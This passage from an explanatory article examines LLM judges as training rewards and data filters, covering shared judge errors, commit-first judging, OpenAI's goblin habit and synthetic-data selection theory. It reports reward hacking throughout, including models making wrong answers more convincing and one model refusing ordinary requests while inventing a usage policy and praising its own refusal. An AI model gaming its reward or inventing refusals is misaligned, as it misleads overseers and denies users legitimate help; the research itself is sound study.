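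The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges accept it. Even so, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown, and an average of 65% over three runs. In the run shown, 255 of the wrong answers it accepted had replaced answers that at least one judge rejected. In 117 of those cases, all three judges had rejected the earlier answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

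### Why a panel shares its members' weakness

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, s, and each judge is more likely to accept it when s is higher. Write q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) for the three judges' chances of accepting it, and suppose that their remaining errors are independent. Then

panel's false-positive rate = average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃.

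The right-hand side is what three fully independent judges would achieve. The panel does worse because answers that fool one judge tend to fool the others.

Suppose half of all wrong answers are clumsy and each judge accepts them 20% of the time, while the other half are convincing and each judge accepts them 90% of the time. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, three judges would all accept the same wrong answer 17% of the time. Here they do so 37% of the time, because they tend to accept the same convincing answers. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, all three judges will accept 73% of them. If training also raises each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer to 99%, nine judges will all accept 91% of them.

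Changing the voting rule doesn't help. Under majority voting, unanimity or an average with a cut-off, an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection. Any rule with this property accepts answers that all the judges are almost certain to accept.

The main problem in Zhou's panel, though, was each judge's leniency rather than the errors they shared. Even if the three judges had erred independently, they would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, the product of their separate rates. Shared errors matter more in larger panels. Nine independent judges with similar error rates would accept only about 10% of wrong answers, but a developer whose judges share errors would not get that reduction.

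Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of the benefit is lost. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which 100 people had labelled every item. If the average correlation between judges' errors is φ, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Neither study trained a model against the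 judges, so these figures describe the overlap at the start of a training loop.

The argument applies only to panels whose members all respond to plausibility. A member such as a program that runs tests, which rejects answers for a different reason, can still catch convincing mistakes.

### Making the judge answer first

An LLM judge can accept far fewer wrong answers if it has to solve the problem itself before comparing answers. When Zhou's prompt told the judge to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Another version required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before making any comparison, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. With that prompt, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the candidate answer from the start.

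That test used 128 questions, so 1.2% amounts to about one wrong answer. The larger test covered all 1,319 questions and hid the candidate answer until the judge had finished. The judge accepted between 1.0% and 1.2% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 96% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 21% for the ordinary judge.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the other model got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of about 7%. Comparing the two rates can also reveal when a judge isn't answering independently. One that appears to solve each problem but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers must be copying the candidate answer, an effect known as anchoring.

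Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement, because the judge that solved the problem also had more tokens for reasoning. In a later experiment with a Gemma model, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the solving judge had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on. The ordinary judge also had to give its score before its explanation. Wahi saw a smaller improvement when a judge gave its reasons before its score without producing an independent answer. Giving both kinds of judge the same token budget would show how much committing to an answer contributes.

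The judge had another advantage that it might not have in a real loop. The same Qwen model solved 93% of problems as a judge and about 20% as the model in training, because only the judge could reason properly. If both could, most of the remaining wrong answers would be on questions the judge also found difficult. If the judge solved only 30% of those questions, and half its errors matched the other model's, it would accept 35% of the wrong answers to them.

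The judge and the model in training are especially likely to make the same errors when the judge's answer comes from that model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these errors can reinforce themselves when a model learns from its own majority vote. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

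Within these limits, the solving judge also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as expected, because training on ground truth had barely raised it in this setting.

### The same effect without training

Best-of-n sampling lets a developer apply strong selection without changing the model. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning enabled, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The model then judged its own programs, and hidden unit tests showed which ones worked.

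The gap between the judge's assessments and the test results grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 when the judge chose from all 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Part of the gap's growth is automatic, since a lenient judge will almost always accept at least one of 16 programs.

The small rise in accuracy is more surprising, because the judge had some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. In a separate measurement on single programs, it accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Filtering those programs with it would have raised the share that were correct from 30% to 46%. A likely explanation is that attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the judge is better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at finding the one good attempt at a hard problem. If so, a filter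 would improve correctness largely by discarding hard problems, which would reduce diversity.

Making the judge commit to its own solution first helped only when the judge was good enough at programming. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap at 16 attempts fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637. Increasing the judge's size from 8 to 14 billion parameters brought almost no further improvement.

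The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the same programs, a Llama judge had a gap of −0.106 under a strict prompt, meaning that it rejected too much, and 0.722 under a lenient one.

### When the gap stays small

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint about models with at most 14 billion parameters, and its largest gap occurred only when the model was prevented from reasoning step by step. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason, it started with 83.6% accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was −0.041, so the judge slightly underestimated the model.

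These smaller gaps don't show that the judge was better, because there were also fewer wrong answers for it to accept. With step-by-step reasoning, it still accepted 54% of them. The gap should stay small for a developer who generates easy questions, but loops such as R-Zero are designed to generate hard ones, and at 50% accuracy the gap can be as large as 0.5.

A replication with Gemma 3 12B, again with low starting accuracy, suggests that chance also affects whether a judge is exploited. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 without a significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a similar split in other work, where five of ten training runs against a pass/fail judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Because results can differ this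 much between runs, one run without exploitation is poor evidence that a judge is safe.

Another of the review's studies also supports the broader finding. As the generator became stronger, the share of wrong answers rejected by a judge without a reference fell from 68% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. In one controlled experiment, rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

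### Accuracy that rose before it collapsed

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using its own verdicts as the reward, but they let it reason step by step. In meta-evaluation, the judge answers a general question about each solution, such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes".

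Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with rewards for matching the true answers. The models had different ways to earn a higher reward, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of Zhou's result. A model that can reason can raise its reward by getting more answers right, but when its reasoning is suppressed, making wrong answers more convincing may be easier.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise while accuracy fell sharply. Solutions began to include empty assurances that their answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the final answer over and over.

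In one published example, the problem is to find how much more food a customer must order to reach an $18 minimum for free delivery. His order costs $15, so the answer is $3. The model answered 12 before showing any working, then gave the cost of the order as $18 and calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

At 90% accuracy the gap can't exceed 0.1, but this limit rises as accuracy falls. A loop that starts with high accuracy can therefore still develop a large gap if its accuracy drops, so the prediction that starting accuracy limits the gap can fail.

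A panel of four models from different families didn't prevent the collapse here either. Averaging their verdicts made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training. Accuracy remained stable when the judge's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the training questions, and declined only slightly when it did so for 1%.

One per cent is only about one question per training batch, so it is surprising that it had any effect. The model in training can't tell which questions come with an answer, so a trick that usually works will occasionally fail. The logarithm may make the penalty for those failures large, since a 90% chance of "yes" earns −0.1 while a 0.1% chance earns −6.9. The slow decline at 1% could still become a collapse with more training, and the experiment covers only one model and one benchmark.

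Anchor data in the training mix leaves a faulty judge's verdicts as they were, but these true answers change the verdicts themselves.

### Blocking one exploit produced others

A reference answer gives less protection when the task is open-ended. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The original model served as the judge. It compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored how similar they were in meaning and how much of the reply's information the prediction contained.

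The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave to real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model could think before answering. Log-probability might fall just because a model becomes more predictable, but people also judged the trained models' replies to be worse. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model's replies won 36.5% of the time, while the judge-trained models' replies never won.

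The model had learned several ways to get higher scores from the judge. It wrote very long replies, confirmed details nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and repeated earlier turns word for word. Sometimes it put several possible replies in brackets. These tricks would raise scores if the judge rewarded replies for containing the real reply's information and barely penalised anything extra, because a reply that covers more possibilities is more likely to include the right one.

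Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. The researchers had chosen the small judge partly because its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 before training, but that evidently didn't guarantee that the two judges would agree on replies optimized to score well.

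Training directly on the real replies worked better. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability to −1.72 and the win rate to 47.25%, close to the 50% expected if people couldn't tell the replies apart. A variant that rewarded the model's thoughts for making the real reply more likely reached a win rate of 49.75%.

### Tasks with no single correct answer

Commit-first judging ends with a comparison of answers, which is easy only when the answers are something like whole numbers. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge has to decide whether they are equivalent, and a plausible program may fool it again. This may be why the repair removed less than half the gap in the coding experiment. Running the code against tests avoids the problem, but someone has to write them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to fill gaps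 in existing test suites were defective and rejected a correct solution.

Having an answer to compare against can also make a judge too strict. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges the correct solutions to physics problems. Cases of crediting a wrong answer fell by 85%, but cases of denying credit to a right one rose from 9 to 12. When the supplied solution was wrong, all five judges rejected a correct answer because it didn't match.

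In a loop that selects training data, this strictness would reduce diversity by removing problems the judge can't solve and valid answers that differ from its own. A judge that wrote its own story first and then selected similar ones would be poorly suited to collecting varied fiction.

Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric (a list of criteria) before reading an answer. The answer then can't influence the criteria, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer meets them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. Stronger judges can reduce mistakes in applying the rubric but do little about its faults.

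*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which answers became more convincing but not more correct. A judge with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on whether an answer included particular points, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims in them. As in the dialogue experiment, the score rewarded including content much more than it penalised adding too much.

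Better reasoning by the judge does not solve this either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models on general requests. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the stronger judge's ratings of the trained models eventually fell as the training reward rose, even with rubrics written by the stronger judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's ratings rose too.

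Most of the answers that received those ratings tricked the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

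## Has this happened in deployed models?

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had used to train the model's style. The account describes a feedback loop, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from an LLM judge.

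### From one personality to the whole model

ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality. In the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation, OpenAI told it to be a playful and wise mentor who would make fun of pretension. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow this prompt and designed one of the rewards to encourage the personality. That reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing words for creatures, so training made such answers more likely.

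The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creatures also became more common in answers without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then make them more common still. The model mentions more creatures in the answers it writes during training, developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, and this makes the model even more likely to mention creatures.

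OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that a model wrote the examples, but its description of the loop implies it.

### How OpenAI found the cause

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. At the time, OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. No benchmark score or training metric had revealed the habit.

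Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the creatures were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This figure alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could produce extra mentions without any training.

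The comparison of rewards is better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers generated during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't, because some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, are more likely to produce these words and may also earn higher rewards for unrelated reasons. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

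If the words made no difference, the reward would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 in favour. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentage doesn't show how large it was. A small preference may have been enough, since in Ferbach and colleagues' retraining model a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a rare phrase about 2.7 times as common after ten rounds.

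The comparison also can't show whether the words themselves raised the reward. The most playful answers may mention goblins more often, and a reward for playfulness should score them higher. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a more ordinary word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose "goblin" appears in 40 of every 1,000 Nerdy answers and in one of every 2,000 others. If both rates double, most uses of the word are still in Nerdy answers, but users without the Nerdy prompt also see it twice as often as before.

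OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but some other reward or dataset that encouraged creature words everywhere could also have caused it. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but it would be expensive.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

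OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users began to see goblins only as often as everyone else. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that triggered the habit most often but left the model itself unchanged.

To prevent the habit in later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this increase came from the fine-tuning examples and how much from reinforcement learning.

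Employees noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The public learned of the instruction when OpenAI posted a document from the Codex software on GitHub. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that it appeared twice in the document. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of animals or creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

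Filtering training data by word removes legitimate examples, which makes the data slightly less varied. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and some uses of "troll" and "pigeon" must be too. Deleting every example with those words would also delete folk tales and questions about birds. A word filter also can't catch a habit that isn't tied to particular words. If the Nerdy reward had given higher scores to a certain joke structure as well, a search for creature names would have missed it.

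### Bad scores or too much repetition?

OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The Nerdy reward may therefore have scored many individual answers correctly, in which case the problem was partly a loss of variety and not just scoring errors.

OpenAI counted particular words and didn't measure the variety of ChatGPT's metaphors or of its answers as a whole. Growth in one kind of metaphor can reduce variety. If a model draws equally on ten kinds of image for its metaphors, the effective number of types is 10. If goblins then grow to half of all metaphors and the other nine kinds share the rest equally, the effective number falls to 6. But a word can also become much more common while overall variety hardly changes.

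What we can learn about LLM judges from this case also depends on the type of scorer. Playfulness is hard to measure with fixed rules, so a model probably produced the score. It could have been an LLM judge given a description of the personality, or a reward model. If it was a reward model, the people whose preferences it learned may have liked the creatures too.

OpenAI explains the growth of the habit better than its origin. It says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and it doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but they can't repeat the audit without the reward and the training data.

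### High ratings for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models judge literary style. The news agency AFP reported his results in March 2026 in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star. He asked the models to rate the literary quality of different versions of a short text out of 10. The plainest version was "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera."

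The other versions became increasingly far-fetched as Heilig added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme were close to meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void", and the models rated it highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and they consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

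This is direct evidence of a preference that a selection loop could exploit, but the work has not yet been peer-reviewed, and The Star gives no scores or sample sizes. Heilig also compared the nonsense with a deliberately flat plain version, which may deserve a low literary score. A developer who selects stories would need to know whether nonsense also outscores good prose.

The scores of the intermediate versions would also help show whether selection could gradually lead to nonsense. A generator seldom writes anything as strange as Heilig's extreme examples, so a judge that overrates them may do no harm at first. But if each small step towards nonsense raises the score, selection can move an evolving pool there by keeping the slightly more ornate version each time. The pool is much less likely to reach that point if only the most extreme text scores well.

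Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and found that the models sometimes evaluated them more favourably and sometimes less. A preference for ornate language could therefore distort judgements about reasoning as well as style, although an effect that varies in direction is harder to exploit in a training loop than one that always raises the score.

He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model may instead have encountered his published phrases in its training data or through a web search. Either way, a model that recognises a test phrase may judge it differently from new text of the same kind, so later tests need new phrases.

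### Did judges shape GPT-5's own prose?

Heilig's ratings show how GPT models judge text, but his explanation for how GPT-5 writes goes beyond that evidence. In 2025 he proposed that training had optimised GPT-5's literary prose for the approval of other language models, which would explain why the prose could impress those models while making little sense to people.

There is some reason to take this seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI used the GPT-5 launch to promote synthetic data as a way to make better models, though this doesn't establish who or what selected the data. The goblin investigation also showed that a reward for style can leave a deployed model with an odd verbal habit, but it concerned a different habit in later models.

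The same pattern could arise without any training against judges. A model that learned from its training text to associate obscure words and dense imagery with literature might write that way and also rate such writing highly. Human raters could also have contributed if they preferred elaborate prose when comparing answers quickly.

OpenAI could investigate by having versions of GPT-5 from different stages of training write stories from the same prompts. If training against a judge caused the problem, the judge's ratings should rise during that training while human readers' ratings stay flat or fall. Outsiders can't check this because they have neither the intermediate versions nor a record of the rewards. The high ratings persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but that doesn't show what caused them, because successive models may share training data.

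### Would human judges do better?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that Heilig's nonsense could "short circuit" a model's rational judgement. He doubted that people are very different, arguing that almost all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. But he thought the effect could leave processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, such as peer review at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

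Language models can share people's biases about literature, but to a different degree. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that readers judged literary writing more favourably when they believed a person had written it, and that the same bias was stronger in AI judges. The Star mentions no human ratings of Heilig's sentences, so we can't tell from his results whether people would have been less impressed by them.

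*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of the same stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. Neither the people nor the LLM judge was told who or what had written each story. People found the human-written and model-written stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the model-written stories. The LLM judge's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 dimensions, and the judge favoured the model-written stories.

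The judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, even though the stories came from different models. A developer who used these scores to select from a mix of human and model writing would tend to discard the human stories. Once only model-written stories remained, the scores on those dimensions would be useless for ranking them.

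Human preference might still favour some of the same writing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) studied kitsch, roughly art that relies on easy sentiment and familiar effects, using ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o extracted each story's premise and wrote a new story of the same length from that premise alone. Human raters recognised the model's writing as kitschy without knowing where it came from, even when they liked it better than the human writing.

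So replacing an LLM judge with readers who vote for the story they prefer could still fill a training set with kitsch. Those readers might help keep it out if the developer asked them specifically how kitschy each story was.

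## When does selection by a judge improve training data?

A judge can make many mistakes and still improve a training set, as long as what it keeps is better than what the generator writes. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show how much room for improvement there can be. They trained a small transformer to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise what a matrix does. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But the candidate it gave the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which candidates were good.

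### How accurate the judge has to be

Feng and colleagues prove a condition for success on yes-or-no questions. Let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the selector keeps an example with a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps one with a wrong label. With unlimited data, a model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets every answer wrong if p is above that value, which they call the breakdown point. The condition is the same as (1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, so the right examples that the selector keeps must outnumber the wrong ones.

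Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A model trained on all of them learns the wrong answers, because they are the majority. A judge that keeps 90% of the right labels and 45% of the wrong ones leaves 360 right and 270 wrong. The model now learns the right answers, even though 43% of its training labels are wrong. With this judge, the breakdown point is 67%, so the model learns the wrong answers only if more than 67% of the labels are wrong before selection.

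The same calculation works for the judges in Zhou's experiments, where the model answered about 80% of the questions wrongly.

| Selector | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | same share | same share | 50% |
| Zhou's ordinary judge, before training | 96% | 65% | 60% |
| The same judge, after training | 97% | 91% | 52% |
| Zhou's judge that solves the problem first | 97% | 1% | 99% |

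By this measure, the ordinary judge was too lenient from the start, while the judge that solved each problem first was strict enough by a wide margin. The comparison is rough because a maths question has many possible wrong answers. If they are all different, the right answer can be the most common one without being the majority. On the other hand, having a majority of correct answers overall doesn't help with a topic on which the judge accepts nearly everything, because correct answers to string problems won't teach a model to solve graph problems.

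Feng and colleagues tested the idea on the eigenvalue task with selectors that kept every accurate prediction and a random share of the inaccurate ones. Without selection, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the generator, which had been trained on 200,000 real ones. Perfect selection nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the selector kept roughly 54% of the inaccurate predictions. At that point, about a third of the new model's training examples were accurate, compared with a fifth before selection.

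That is a strong result for imperfect selectors, but these selectors made mistakes at random, so the new model had no pattern of mistakes to learn. An LLM judge's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as favoring answers that sound confident.

A second experiment shows that a model that writes better summaries isn't always better at selecting them. A Llama 2 model, the generator, summarised news articles, and different selectors chose which summaries to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries to which Llama 3 assigned the highest probability worked no better than training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own selection produced a model that beat the generator. Feng and colleagues think Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and they note that the generator had not trained on many of the articles. The breakdown points they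 estimated from the data predicted this ranking of the selectors, so measuring φ and ψ on a labelled sample is a better way to choose a judge than relying on its general ability.

### What happens over many rounds

The theorem covers one round of selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a biased selector filters the data every round. The generator is a linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several inputs. In each round, the generator produces data from its current estimate, the selector accepts the points close enough to its own estimate of the relationship, and the generator fits a new estimate to those points.

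A single round of selection makes the estimate less noisy but biases it towards the selector's own errors, so it helps when the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds with growing samples, the estimate converges to the value the selector favors. A stricter selector speeds up convergence but doesn't change that value.

Suppose a generator is estimating a number whose true value is 10. It starts at 8, the judge's estimate is 11, and each round of selection halves the generator's distance to 11. The generator's next four estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then 0.25, but rises to 0.63 and 0.81 over the next two rounds and approaches 1. The generator ends up more accurate than it began, but less accurate than it was after two rounds. If it had started at 9.5, its error would eventually have doubled, so a more accurate generator needs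 a more accurate judge for selection to help in the long run.

Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a selector trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. Over 40 rounds, the generator's distance from real images, measured by FID, fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without selection, the images became much worse. Selectors trained on fewer real images improved the output less, and the weakest made it worse.

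The strong selector had been trained on far more real images than the generator, so its choices added information that the generator lacked. A model that judges its own output has no such advantage. Yi and colleagues also selected images within each digit to keep the easiest digits from dominating the selected data. A judge that applies one cut-off to the whole pool would not prevent this.

When the check is exact, the loop can in theory keep improving the model until it answers everything correctly. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Escaping Collapse* for a loop that trains on the model's correct answers and sends the prompts the model got wrong to an outside source. That source can be wrong most of the time, as long as some minimum share of its answers is right in every round. But the proof assumes that the filter on the model's own answers never makes a mistake, so it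 applies to a program that checks answers and not to an LLM judge.

They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The outside source was a copy of the original model that made extra attempts at the failed problems. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K (maths) and MBPP (Python) problems solved.

| Training | GSM8K test | MBPP test | MBPP training problems, one attempt | MBPP training problems, any of 32 attempts |
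|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
| All its own answers, five rounds | 15.3 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 39.6 |
| Its correct answers only, five rounds | 37.1 | 32.0 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Correct answers plus outside source, five rounds | 44.6 | 32.8 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 99.7 |

In the tests, the training loop made the model worse without selection, but with selection it did as well as or better than training on human solutions. The outside source clearly helped in maths but helped only slightly on the MBPP test, where Amin and colleagues had just 374 training problems.

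### Human labels or a judge's, for the same money

Developers without an exact check can pay people to compare answers, but this is expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, to give helpful answers or to summarise forum posts.

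An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations and posts, with two candidate answers or summaries for each. Qwen3-32B then compared each pair 32 times, with the candidates in random order each time, and the majority vote decided which was better. A human-labelled example cost an estimated $1.30, while a synthetic one cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Judging accounted for more than 98% of the synthetic cost. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations.

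Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. For helpfulness, the best human dataset did better than synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. For summaries, human data never caught up. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate against reference summaries was 0.59 for human data and 0.72 for synthetic data. The lower price of synthetic data can't fully explain this gap, because $200 buys about as many synthetic summary pairs as the $13,000 human dataset contained, and most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first $100.

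The gains from synthetic data also stopped early. One model's helpfulness win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that examples from a single generator and a single judge add less and less new information. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

The evidence on the judges' reliability is limited. On average, 91.9% of the labelling judge's votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with its majority verdict, as did 88.1% of its votes on a summary pair. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right. Banerjee and colleagues compared human labels with those of a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, which picked the winners in the final evaluation. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. For helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time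 and with each other 80% of the time. For summaries, they agreed with the judge 78% and 66% of the time and with each other 60% of the time. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so the humans' agreement on summaries is a weak standard for the judge to match.

The evaluation used an LLM judge, which could also favour models trained on another judge's choices. Its instructions for summaries put clean formatting and brevity ahead of accuracy. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data, so the latter may have lost some comparisons because of length.

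Human data was not reliably good either. Training on a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse. But the experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their texts as well as their labels. It doesn't show how much the judge's choices contributed, because no model was trained on synthetic pairs with a randomly chosen winner.

### Judge selection against random selection

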